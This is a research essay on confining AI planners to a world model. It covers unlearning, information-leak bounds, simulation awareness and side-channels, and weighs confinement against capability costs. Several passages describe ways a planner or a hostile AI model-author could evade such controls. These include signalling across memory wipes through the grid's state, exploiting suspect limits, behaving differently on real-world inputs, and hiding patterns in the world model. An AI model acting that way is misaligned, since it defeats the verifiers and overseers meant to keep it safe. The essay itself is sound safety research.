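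How fast a model relearns from text on the excluded topic matters most when someone is trying to restore the knowledge. A simulator without temperature contains no text about temperature, so the greater concern for a planner is whether *unrelated* training brings the knowledge back. On this point, the evidence against removing knowledge after training is fairly strong. Circuit breaking failed quickly under fine-tuning on Wikipedia. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, also warns that unrelated training may accidentally bring back suppressed behaviour, especially if developers choose settings such as the learning rate badly. A planner might pass every test of ignorance after unlearning and then recover the knowledge while it practises in the simulator.

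Another option is to leave the knowledge in the model and train the model not to use it. Instructions alone are not enough, since *Reading or Remembering?* cites a study in which models recalled economic statistics even when told to respect a historical cutoff. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) use reinforcement learning that first penalises any claim relying on information from after a given date, and rewards good forecasts only once such claims have stopped. They prove that this training steadily reduces leakage and converges to a model that doesn't leak.

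They chose this approach over erasing facts because the same fact may be legitimate evidence for one forecast and a leak in another. Similarly, the knowledge a planner should use changes whenever engineers update the world model. If they add heat, the planner should know about heat from then on. But a planner trained this way still has the excluded knowledge in its weights, and only its training keeps it from using that knowledge. That may be good enough for a forecasting model, which has no obvious motive to cheat, but confinement is meant for planners that might have one.

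### Named topics and unknown gaps

Filtering and unlearning both require a description of what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues had 24,453 documents on risky biology, and Rathi and Radford had a definition of medicine. Confinement has to exclude every fact that the world model neither contains nor implies, and nobody can list those facts. A fact that must be excluded may also be far narrower than any field of study, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

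Filtering the planner's training data would help mainly with dangerous omissions from the world model that people know about but can't yet model. Engineers would add any other omissions they could list to the world model instead.

Filtering the pretraining data can still make an unconfined planner safer by removing topics that would help it cheat. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about how developers test and monitor AI systems. A planner's developer could also filter out the verifier's source code and reports of its past bugs. This would make sabotage harder, but it wouldn't stop the planner from using a fact about heat that nobody had thought to filter.

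Developers could also reverse the filter and keep only text whose every claim follows from the world model. For a model of a power grid, that would exclude nearly everything ever written. Pure mathematics is true in any world, but textbooks teach it with examples about hanging cables and cooling metal, so they would fail the filter too. The remaining text would contain no information about the world beyond what the world model implies, so developers might as well generate their training data from the world model.

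Developers can avoid this leakage by training the planner from scratch. With random starting weights, $I(W;\pi_0 \mid M)$ is zero, so the planner stays confined however long it trains, as long as no other information about the world enters during training. This guarantee doesn't require developers to know what the world model is missing, but they lose everything useful that pretraining would have taught the planner.

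## Leakage through the simulator, real-world testing and deployment

A planner trained from scratch in the world model can still pick up outside knowledge. Developers may test it on the real grid, and operators will give it live readings. People with outside knowledge also wrote the simulator it trains in, and the simulator's crude parts may reveal something about the outside world.

Computer security has an older confinement problem, which is to keep information in, whereas the developers of a confined planner want to keep it out. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program that might secretly pass the data on to its owner. Information can leak in similar ways in both problems. For example, the program's owner has to see the bill for its services, and the program could encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that a strict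 format for bills would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that cutting it to zero would take more drastic measures. Forbidding the program all contact with other programs would be enough, but Lampson considered it impractical. A more practical option is to accept some leakage and limit the amount, which developers can also do for a planner.

### Testing on the real grid

Suppose developers train eight planners in the same world model from different random starting weights, run each on the real grid for a week, and keep the best one. Let $R$ stand for all the random numbers used in training and $J$ for the number of the winner, from 1 to 8. The chosen planner depends only on $M$, $R$ and $J$, and $R$ has nothing to do with the world, so

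$$I(W;\pi \mid M) \le I(W;J \mid M,R) \le H(J) \le \log_2 8 = 3.$$

Choosing among $k$ candidates leaks at most $\log_2 k$ bits, however long the tests last, as long as the choice is the only thing that comes back from them. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) gives the same limit for a stricter measure, based on how much easier it becomes to guess a fact. By that measure, 3 bits can make a correct guess about the world at most eight times as likely.

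A good planner normally contains much more information than this. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proved that the best policy for an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions contains $n \log_2 m$ bits about that environment, if all possible environments were equally likely beforehand. With 100 states and eight actions, that is 300 bits, or 3 bits per state.

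But a single bit is enough to indicate whether line A loses capacity in heat. Suppose four of the eight planners happen to send less power through line A on days of high demand. In a hot week those four overload it less, so the winner will probably be one of them. The winner then carries some information about heat, although it was never given temperature data. This leak is fairly benign, because the selection favours planners whose plans work on the real grid.

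Developers rarely stop after one round. They might make eight variations of the winner, test those, and repeat. The information from successive choices adds up:

$$I(W;J_1,\dots,J_t \mid M,R) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} I(W;J_i \mid J_1,\dots,J_{i-1},M,R) \le t \log_2 k.$$

Ten rounds with eight options each can reveal up to 30 bits, as much as a single choice among about a billion planners. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same rule to a program that learns over successive episodes, and notes that the total can never exceed the program's initial uncertainty about what it is learning. A hundred rounds can therefore reveal at most one bit about any single yes-or-no question, though they could settle up to 300 such questions.

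| What comes back from the real grid | Most bits that can reach the planner |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail for one planner | 1 |
| The best of 8 planners, once | 3 |
| The best of 8 planners, in 10 rounds | 30 |
| The best of 8 planners, in 100 rounds | 300 |
| A log of 1,000 readings of 16 bits each | 16,000 |

A pass-or-fail test usually reveals much less than one bit. If planners pass 99% of the time, the result carries about 0.08 bits on average.

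Developers can keep to such a limit by separating the people who test from the people who train. The testers would see everything that happens on the grid but report only the winner's number. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) deals with analysts who keep reusing the same test data. It uses the length of the answers they receive to bound how much those answers can reveal about the data, and proves that further processing cannot raise the bound. The trainers could therefore use a 3-bit report however they liked without bringing more than 3 bits of information from the test into training.

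Training a planner on real results leaks more information into it than using those results to choose among finished planners. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to software for training language models, repeats a rule of thumb that a common family of reinforcement learning methods extracts about one bit of information per episode. By that estimate, 10,000 practice runs on the real grid would give the planner about 10,000 bits.

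It would be safer to put the real data into the world model. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a method for legged robots that uses recordings of real movement to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, then retrains the policy entirely inside the corrected model. If the verifier also uses the corrected model, it has the new facts too. The correction may overwrite something the policy already learned from the old model, so developers would have to retrain the policy from random weights or keep the old model as part of $M$.

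### Learning during use

Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must keep no memory between calls, and COOL-MC likewise accepts only planners without memory. A planner with memory can learn about the real world while it works, even if its weights never change.

OpenAI's robot hand is an early example. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a neural network with memory to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. The network trained only in simulation, where the training program varied the physics at random and widened the ranges as the network improved. By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth, and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. The researchers did not try to match the simulated cube's dynamics to those of a real one.

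On the real hand, the best network completed a full solution in two of ten trials and at least half of a solution in six. A network trained with narrower, hand-chosen ranges never got halfway. OpenAI explained that the wide variety forces the network to learn to identify and adjust to the physics of whatever environment it is in.

Akkaya and colleagues tested this explanation in simulation, where they could control the physics. Over 10,000 trials, the network's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds. When they wiped the network's memory mid-trial, it slowed down again and then recovered. They also trained a second network to predict the cube's size from the first network's memory. They split the possible sizes into eight equal ranges, and uncertainty about the size fell from 3 bits to about 2 in less than five seconds. The memory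 held less information about the cube's mass, which probably mattered less for the task.

Newer policies can adapt to much bigger surprises. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained a single walking policy on about 100,000 randomly generated simulated robots. Earlier walking policies typically remembered a few hundred milliseconds, but this one remembers many seconds, including its previous attempts. The researchers then ran it on real robots it had never trained on:

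- On a robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors, it fell at the first attempt and walked stably on the third.
- When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it learned to walk on the other three legs within 2 to 3 seconds.
- When they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds, then found that it could move by swinging its thighs widely.

None of the simulated robots had three legs or severed legs. The policy had learned a general method for finding out how a body works, and it applied that method to these new bodies. This matters for confinement because, even if the policy's weights contain only information from the simulator, after a few seconds its memory also contains information about the new body.

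A planner for the power grid could learn the same way. Suppose developers train it on many simulated grids in which line A's limit is anywhere from 80 to 100 MW. It would learn to look for signs of a low limit, such as unusual power losses, and on a hot day it might work out that line A can carry only 80 MW. This is harmless if the verifier has checked the planner for every limit in that range, because the proof already covers 80 MW. But the planner could also adapt to conditions outside the range, as LocoFormer did, and would then have a fact that the verifier lacks.

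The live readings limit how much the planner can learn, but ten readings a minute of 12 bits each add up to 172,800 bits a day, which is too high a limit to be reassuring. Developers could choose a planner that does not adapt. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) notes that standard training with random physics produces policies that cope with all the variations without identifying which one they are in. Such a policy leaks less, but it has to act cautiously where an adaptive one could use the line's full capacity.

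Operators could also wipe the planner's memory at intervals, but this would only keep out facts that take longer than one interval to learn. A planner wiped every week might notice on a hot day that line A is performing poorly, but not that this happens every summer.

A planner could get around the wipes by leaving information in the world for its next run. Lampson showed that a program can send messages just by opening and closing files, if another program can check which files are in use. A planner might similarly signal its next run by leaving a battery at 61% charge instead of 62%. It would be unlikely to learn to do this unless its training included wipes and rewarded results across them.

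### An AI that writes the world model

Lampson's rule was that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too. A planner relies on whoever wrote its world model. In the Open Agency Architecture, language models would write most of the world model, as Gemini did for board games. Those language models may already encode the fact that heat lowers line A's limit.

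A hostile author could do damage without any help from the planner. If it deliberately left temperature out of the world model, even an honest, perfectly confined planner would overload line A on hot days. The author could also choose which harmful plan the planner finds by placing the error where it makes that plan score best.

The formal definition of confinement does not protect against this, because it treats everything in $M$ as known to the checker. Suppose the author sets the price of electricity on line A at £20.01 on days that are likely to be hot and £20.00 on other days. The planner could learn to treat the two kinds of day differently. The condition $I(W;\pi \mid M) = 0$ would still hold, even though nobody had noticed the pattern or knew what it meant.

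By Lampson's rule, the developers must either trust the author or confine it. They cannot confine it, because it needs knowledge of the world to write anything. Lampson faced the same difficulty with the operating system, which everyone had to trust because it could not be confined. Confining the planner therefore moves the problem of trust to the author without solving it.

The move may still be worthwhile. Dalrymple would use AIs of roughly human ability to write the model and keep the more powerful AI for planning, so the AI writing the model would be the less dangerous of the two. Its output is also easier to check, because scientific principles are usually much simpler than the plans that rely on them. People can read a false limit or an odd price and question it, but they can easily miss an omission, such as a model that leaves out temperature.

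Developers could ask several AIs to write the model separately and investigate every difference. If three AIs each had an independent 10% chance of omitting heat, all three would omit it only once in 1,000 times. But AIs that learned from the same text probably overlook many of the same things, and hostile ones might coordinate. Measurements from the real grid are a better check because they don't depend on any AI's honesty, but they reveal the error only if someone measures line A on a hot day.

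### Whether a planner would guess that its world is a simulation

Simulators simplify the systems they model. A power grid simulator might update only every five minutes, round every flow to the nearest megawatt, or treat a whole district as a single customer. A capable planner might conclude from such patterns that its world is artificial.

Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, argued that developers can prevent this. The paper proposes raising human-level AIs in simulated worlds, called simboxes, to test whether the AIs turn out altruistic. The worlds would be historical or fantasy settings with magic in place of technology, and the AIs would have no words for computation or simulation. Their senses would develop to suit the simulated physics, so an AI raised in a cartoon world would not find it odd. Cannell also argued that intelligence achieves little without accumulated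 knowledge, so Einstein, if raised in a village around 400 BCE, would probably have become a farmer, or at best another Plato.

Cannell was more worried that the AIs would invent religions. An AI that expects a god to judge it has a reason to behave well whatever its real aims are, which would spoil the test. People have repeatedly invented such beliefs without knowing about computers. Cannell conceded that Plato vaguely anticipated the idea of a simulated world and that some Gnostics believed in an early version of it. A superintelligence with vast computing power might also infer roughly what the outer world is like, but Cannell expected that this would take about as much computing as all of human civilisation, and that people would notice.

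Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, strongly supported testing in simboxes as an extra layer of protection, but was less optimistic that developers could both keep the AIs ignorant and learn what they need from the tests. Withholding the concept of computation makes escape less likely but also makes the simulation less like reality. An AI that is safe without the concept may become unsafe once it learns about computation. Cannell replied that people born today are not noticeably less moral by nature than people born 2,000 years ago, so a sound design should stay safe after the AI learns the concept.

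Other critics think an advanced AI would easily guess that its world is a computation, for instance by noticing that nothing in it has enough computing power to have produced the AI. The AI researcher Nate Soares makes a related argument against trying to keep an AI unsure whether it is still in training. He argues that reality is the first environment the AI encounters that is large enough to explain where it and its makers came from. Reality also contains far more computing power than the AI has, as the AI can confirm by experimenting on turbulent fluids, for example. Its physical laws seem simple, whereas a game like Minecraft is full of arbitrary details and has signs in English. Soares concedes that developers could in principle fake all of this by tampering with the AI's internal checks, but he expects them to miss something as the AI becomes more capable.

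Soares and Cannell could both be right. Soares's argument is strongest when the AI reaches the real world and can compare it with the worlds it was in earlier, while Cannell's concerns an AI that has only ever known one world. Nobody has tested this on an AI as capable as they have in mind, so the disagreement rests mostly on intuitions about how much such an AI could infer from very little evidence.

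A confined planner that guesses it is in a simulation gains no information beyond $M$, because the world model implies the same things about the real world whether or not the planner suspects a simulation. For example, a planner that correctly concludes that someone built its world still doesn't know that heat affects line A.

The guess could still help it find the model's weak points. Suppose the model has limits for 50 lines, of which five are wrong. A plan that relies on one limit chosen at random has a 10% chance of using a wrong one. Now suppose 40 of the limits are precise figures such as 97.3 MW and ten are round numbers such as 100 MW. A planner that suspects a human author might think the round numbers are guesses. If all five errors are among them, a plan that relies on a round number chosen at random has a 50% chance of using a wrong limit. The planner would not know whether the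 true limit was higher or lower, but a hostile planner could take that chance. Developers can reduce this risk by searching for suspicious numbers themselves and replacing them with wide ranges.

A planner could also behave differently once it leaves the simulator. If the simulator rounds every flow to a whole megawatt, a reading of 83.27 MW can occur only on the real grid. The verifier checks the planner's behaviour only in the model's states, none of which contains such a reading, so a planner could pass every check and still act completely differently when it first receives a fractional reading. Ordinary training gives it no reason to develop this behaviour, and operators can rule it out by rounding live readings exactly as the simulator does.

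### Securing the computer

Unintended signals can also reach a planner through the machine it runs on. Lampson pointed out that a program can send a message by varying how heavily it loads a computer, because other programs slow down in response. A planner that could time its own calculations could detect these slowdowns. It might also learn something about the weather, because computer chips often slow down when they get hot.

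Dalrymple's plans would block such *input side-channels* through deterministic execution, in which a program's declared inputs completely determine what it does. The planner could not read a clock or detect how busy the machine was. Auditors could also repeat the training with the recorded inputs and random numbers and check that they got exactly the same planner.

Dalrymple would also have developers formally verify the isolation software before training any AI large enough to cause a serious accident. Other measures would strictly control access to the hardware and erase everything if someone breaks into the data centre. The planner's output would have to be too simple to hide a copy of a powerful AI. These last measures mainly keep information in, as Lampson's did, though controlling access to the hardware also makes it harder to slip extra data to the planner.

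Deterministic execution does not prevent leaks through the declared inputs. If the world model's author hid something in it, the planner would receive it every time the training was repeated. The developers' choice of a winner is also an input, and it could still carry up to 3 bits after auditors confirmed that it was a number from 1 to 8. During use, the live readings are declared inputs too. Operators could avoid that leak with a fixed schedule, which takes no readings, but a fixed schedule could not reroute power when a line fails.

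## What confinement costs in capability

Keeping knowledge away from a planner makes it learn more slowly, because it has to discover by practice what pretraining would have taught it. Even after unlimited practice, it may do worse than a planner that can use facts the world model lacks.

### When the checker sets the ceiling

Some of the lost performance is due to the verifier and would be lost with any planner. For example, line A could carry 110 MW in a hard frost, which would cut the cost of supplying the town from £4,000 to £3,800 an hour. A confined planner can't propose this because it has no information about frost. But a planner with that information would do no better, since the world model limits line A to 100 MW and the verifier would reject the plan.

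Confinement itself makes the best achievable plan worse only when outside knowledge would help a planner choose among plans that all pass. Suppose the town needs an extra 20 MW for an hour on some evenings, and the world model treats this as random, with a probability of one half. The operator can book the extra power in advance for £600, or wait and buy it at the last minute for £1,400 if it is needed. Both plans always meet demand, so both pass. A confined planner compares £600 with an average of £700 and books every evening. A planner with the outside knowledge that the extra demand comes on evenings with televised football would book only on those evenings, at an average cost of £300. The verifier would pass that plan too, because the operator could still buy power at the last minute if demand rose on an evening without a booking. Confinement therefore costs an average of £300 an evening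 in this example.

To measure how much confinement reduces capability, developers would have to run a confined and an unconfined planner under the same verifier. If they compared the confined planner with an unchecked AI, they would blame confinement for losses that the verifier causes.

### How much prior knowledge speeds up learning

People bring a lot of knowledge to a new video game, and Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much it helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it in several ways that hid familiar cues but left the layout and the shortest route unchanged. In one version, for example, the ladders, key and enemies were all plain blocks. A separate group of 120 people played each version, without instructions:

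| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects looked like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects had misleading looks, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues were hidden | 20 | 40 |

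Misleading cues slowed players more than missing ones did, so prior knowledge helps only if it fits the task. The figures in the last row are rough, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing. The players in that row still knew that objects fall and that the left key moves a character left.

Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a reinforcement learning program that started from scratch, using a smaller game because the program could not have solved the larger one. People needed about 3,000 actions with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the cues hidden, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the cues closed only a small part of the gap. The rest may come from knowledge that people could still use with the cues hidden, or people may learn more from each action. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how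 much of the program's slowness was due to ignorance.

In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on the same stretch of Super Mario Land, using closely related versions of one reinforcement learning method. One was a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters that could read text and images. The other was a much smaller network with random starting weights. The smaller network made slow progress when it could choose from all 22 button combinations. After the researchers cut these to 8 that people typically use, it reached a score similar to the pretrained model's, but needed about twice as many samples. Those eight combinations are a small piece of outside knowledge, so developers of a confined planner would have to put them in the world model.

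A factor of two is modest, but the game favoured learning from scratch because it rewarded every step forward. Prior knowledge matters more when rewards are rare. Suppose a reward comes only after five particular actions in a row. A learner that picks at random among 22 actions succeeds about once in 5 million attempts, and one that picks among 8 succeeds about once in 33,000. A learner whose prior knowledge gives it a 50% chance of picking each action correctly succeeds about once in 32. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) gives much the same reason for starting from pretrained models: they spend less time exploring states that lead nowhere.

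Broad knowledge was not enough to play the game well, however. The first five levels average 2,316 units in length, and the pretrained model covered 270 of them before it practised. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, covered 310. After reinforcement learning alone, the 8-billion-parameter model covered 1,355. Most of the improvement came from practice in the environment, and a confined planner can practise as much as its developers' budget allows.

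Pretraining can also improve the final behaviour. *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025) found that a pretrained robot policy took 81 steps on average to complete a task from a standard set, while one trained from scratch took 102. It is unclear whether the policy trained from scratch would have caught up with more training.

### A limit on general planners

The ceiling depends on how many different goals a planner has to achieve. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Their theorem has four assumptions:

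- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
- The odds of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, and never change.
- The agent has at least two actions to choose from and does not choose at random.
- For every goal that consists of up to $n$ steps in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

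Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who gives the agent different goals and watches what it does can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof infers a probability from the agent's choices. Let $P$ be the chance that line A overloads on a day at full load. The agent has to run the line at full load for 100 days, and must commit at the start to either at most $k$ overloads or more than $k$. A competent agent commits to the more likely outcome. If its choice changes as $k$ passes about 10, then $P$ must be about 10%.

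With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 4.5 percentage points when $P$ is 10%. When $P$ is 0.1%, the error can be as large as 0.47 points, almost five times $P$. So an agent can be competent in this sense and still be badly wrong about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only for the next state needs no model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of the environment, so a planner cannot avoid needing a model by randomising.

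A confined planner's only source for these probabilities is the world model, so the theorem implies a limit on what it can do when the model is wrong. Suppose each day has an independent 10% chance of being hot, which makes the true chance of an overload at full load $P = 0.1$. The world model leaves out temperature and gives a chance of zero. Richens and colleagues point out that for an agent that is competent according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model. The estimate from the confined planner will therefore be $\hat{P} = 0$. If the planner were also competent in the real world, the estimate would have to be close to the true value:

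$$0.1 \le \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}, \quad\text{so}\quad n - 1 \le \frac{18}{1-\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, this gives $n \le 21$, so the planner cannot stay within 10% of the best possible success rate on every goal with more than 21 steps. It fails, for example, when offered a choice between 21 days at full load without an overload and another task with an 80% chance of success. It chooses the 21 days because the model gives them a 100% chance of success, but the real chance is $0.9^{21}$, or about 11%.

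The same argument works for any error. If the model gets some probability wrong by $\Delta$, and the planner meets the standard $\delta$ inside the model, then it can meet the same standard in reality only if

$$n - 1 \le \frac{2}{(1-\delta)\Delta^2}.$$

A model that is ten times as accurate therefore allows goals up to 100 times as long. This formula gives a length beyond which the planner must fail at some goal, whereas the earlier formula for a safe horizon gave a distance within which an imperfect model cannot badly mislead a planner.

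Unconfined planners need accurate knowledge just as much, but they can get it from more sources. The limit also applies only to planners that must be able to pursue any goal. A planner with one job needs to know only what affects the best way to do it, and the error about line A wouldn't matter to a planner that never uses that line.

Richens and colleagues suggest using the theorem to extract knowledge from capable agents, which could raise the limit on what a confined planner can do. Developers could train an unconfined agent, infer what it has learned from its choices, and add that to the world model. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But the method recovers probabilities only for states that people have already defined, so it would not reveal that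 temperature matters if those states leave it out. It also assumes that the agent is really trying to achieve the goals it is given.

### Where confinement costs little

Outside knowledge helps least when the world model contains everything relevant to the task. AlphaZero became the strongest chess program of its time with almost nothing but the rules. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests whether this also holds for more practical puzzles, such as delivering packages by truck. It compares language models with classical planners, which know only what is in the domain file, on 360 newly created tasks.

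The best classical planner solved 234 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The researchers then replaced every name in the files with a random string, so that nothing in them referred to trucks or packages. This made no difference to the classical planners, but Gemini's score fell by 14 to 231, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152. The renaming did not remove all of Gemini's prior knowledge, since Gemini still recognised four of the eight types of puzzle from their structure. The classical planners typically needed seconds on a single processor core, while the language models ran on large clusters of chips.

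Physics simulators are less exact than a domain file, yet robots trained in them can beat people. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against three human world champions in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the small neural network that controlled the drone's motors 500 times a second. The network had three layers of 64 neurons and learned to fly entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning.

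The tournament results make the drone look slightly more reliable than it was. None of its three human opponents has a recorded finishing time for the race against it, and the drone has none for the final. The evidence for its speed is clearer, since its fastest time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, while the human pilots who finished in the later rounds took between 19.14 and 20.74 seconds.

The team used real data mostly outside the controller. After a crash or repair, they flew the drone round the track with one of their slower controllers and used the images to recalibrate the camera. They also knew the real flight times of the six controllers they trained, but a single choice among six carries at most 2.6 bits of information. Swift, an earlier drone that beat champions, had used motion-capture data to correct its estimates of its own position. The table-tennis robot needed much more real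 data and still lost to every advanced player. A race track stays the same from lap to lap, whereas a table-tennis opponent looks for shots the robot can't return. The team's drone did worse when other drones got in its way. It came third in a four-drone race because it had no means of avoiding collisions.

The drone team had to choose between speed and caution even on a fixed track. They varied the simulated drone's properties at random during training, as OpenAI had done for its robot hand. Their two slowest controllers, which took 22 to 24 seconds, had trained with most properties varying by 50%. The fastest had trained with narrower ranges, some only 15% or 20%. Other settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranges, but it is consistent with the idea that uncertainty reduces a planner's performance. Engineers can narrow the ranges while keeping the planner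 confined by adding more precise measurements of the drone to the world model.

### Where it costs a lot

Research is probably among the worst cases. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate materials for a battery, 10 of which would work, and the world model covers the safety of the tests but not the chemistry that makes a battery last. A confined planner cannot tell which candidates are more promising, so it will need 91 tests on average to find the first that works. If a planner that can draw on the published literature narrows the list to 50 candidates that include 8 of the 10, it will need about 6. Confinement accounts for nearly all of that difference, because the verifier would approve a test of any of the 1,000 candidates.

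Dealing with people is hard for a different reason. Nobody has an explicit model of a person good enough to practise on, so developers use language models instead. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained AI agents for customer service on a benchmark in which another language model plays the customer. An agent that practised only with such a customer might be confined in the formal sense, if the same language model were part of the world model. But that language model was trained on much of the internet, and its replies could give the agent almost any fact about the world. A verifier also could not check plans against everything such a model might do.

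Agents that start with random weights can learn some tasks that involve language, but their knowledge may still come from a pretrained model. *ZeroHero* (2026) trained agents with at most 50 million parameters on tasks that included buying a product that matches a written request. They learned that task from examples produced by a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. The agents need much less compute to run than that model, but they aren't confined, because they learned from its output.

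Software is a mixed case. Programming languages have exact rules, so a planner could learn from the rules alone to write programs that meet a formal specification. But most requests for software aren't formal. Someone who asks for a web page where customers can pay by card expects the programmer to know about refunds, fraud and banking systems, and would have to explain all of this to a confined planner.

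Cannell and a critic of Cannell's simboxes disagreed about whether a richer simulation could supply the missing experience. The critic objected that today's AIs learn quickly only because human civilisation has already produced the data. Without text from our world, the simulation would have to produce an equivalent record, which would be more like simulating a civilisation than training one AI. Cannell replied that people become intelligent without reading the internet. Cannell estimated that an AI that learns as efficiently as a brain would need only 20 or 30 years of experience, at a computing cost of less than $10 million, and that the simulated world could be not much more complex than Minecraft.

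Cannell's figure depends on AIs that learn about as efficiently as people, and the 4 million actions in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues show how much less efficiently a program can learn. The two sides were also discussing different proposals. Cannell wanted to test designs in the simulation and then retrain the successful one with modern knowledge, so the simulation would add roughly one training run to the total, whereas a confined planner is never retrained with that knowledge.

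### Mathematics

In mathematics, confinement should in principle only slow a prover down. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so a prover that starts with the axioms and has unlimited time has all the facts it needs. In practice, the leading provers of 2026 are broadly pretrained language models. Many of them write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks each step, so people can trust a proof that passes even if the prover wasn't confined. The reason to confine a prover would be to limit its potential for seeking power, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggested.

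Geometry is a good test of whether provers need broad knowledge, because researchers have built strong geometry provers with and without it. They used a specialised proof engine instead of Lean, which is less convenient for geometry. The engine can draw every conclusion that follows from a diagram by standard rules, but it often can't finish a proof until it is given a helpful extra point or line. The neural network mainly suggests these additions.

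The original AlphaGeometry learned from 100 million problems that its developers had generated with the engine itself, according to *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025). A prover trained on such data alone is close to being confined. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach and started from a general language model with 32 billion parameters. They compared their system, InternGeometry, with two specialists on 50 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

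| System | Type | Training examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialist | 300 million | 42 |
| SeedGeometry | Specialist | 230 million | 43 |
| InternGeometry | General language model | 13,000 | 44 |

The general model needed about 20,000 times fewer geometry examples, not counting its pretraining text. It solved only one or two more problems, too small a difference to mean much. All three systems failed on five of the problems. Zhao and colleagues explain that the problems their system failed on mostly involve calculations that such engines cannot express, so the limit here came largely from the checker.

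*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) gives a more direct comparison of two networks, each with about 3 billion parameters, trained on the same geometry data. One started from scratch, while the other had already trained on mathematical text. The second predicted the data better at first, but after 200 billion tokens the two did equally well, and they solved a similar number of Olympiad problems. They suggested somewhat different additions to the diagrams, so a system that used both could do better than either one.

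In geometry, then, prior knowledge greatly reduces the training a prover needs but hardly improves the best performance it can reach. This may not hold for research mathematics. An engine can generate hundreds of millions of geometry problems, and a prover can learn most of what it needs from them. Proving a new theorem often requires inventing definitions or borrowing methods from a distant field, and a pretrained model's training data describes centuries of such work. A confined prover would have to rediscover whatever it needed, without guidance on which of the countless true statements are worth proving.

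### Tasks that suit a confined planner

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme lists criteria for choosing the programme's first applications. Dalrymple wrote them for systems built on pretrained models, but several also predict where confinement would reduce capability only slightly.

The most important condition is that the domain should be "known in principle". Scientists should broadly agree on how it works and be able to measure it in enough detail, so that the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts or the amount of computation. Experts can then write most of the relevant facts into the world model, and a planner gains little from other sources. The domain should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that small initial differences don't come to dominate later outcomes. Otherwise even an accurate model would be of little use for long plans.

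Another criterion in the thesis, which bears on the speed of learning, is that problems should come in many sizes, from almost trivial to larger than anyone can handle today. A planner without prior knowledge could start with a grid of three power lines, where even random actions sometimes work, and move on to larger grids as it improves. According to the thesis, domains where people already have some working method are also preferable. That method would give developers something to compare a confined planner with.

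Balancing an electricity grid, allocating radio channels in a mobile network and managing stock in a supply chain meet these criteria fairly well. Some other candidates in the thesis look less suitable for a confined planner. Planning research and development depends on facts nobody has discovered yet, and robots that work around people need some understanding of what those people are likely to do. Weather forecasts rest on solid physics but are sensitive to small differences in initial conditions, so a planner could rely on them only for short periods.

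A domain can also be known in principle while its world model is incomplete. The grid in the running example meets the criterion, but its world model leaves out heat. For such a domain, the most useful spending may be on experts who look for omissions, because each fact they add makes the verifier more reliable and raises the limit on what the confined planner can do.

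## Whether competition makes broadly knowledgeable planners unavoidable

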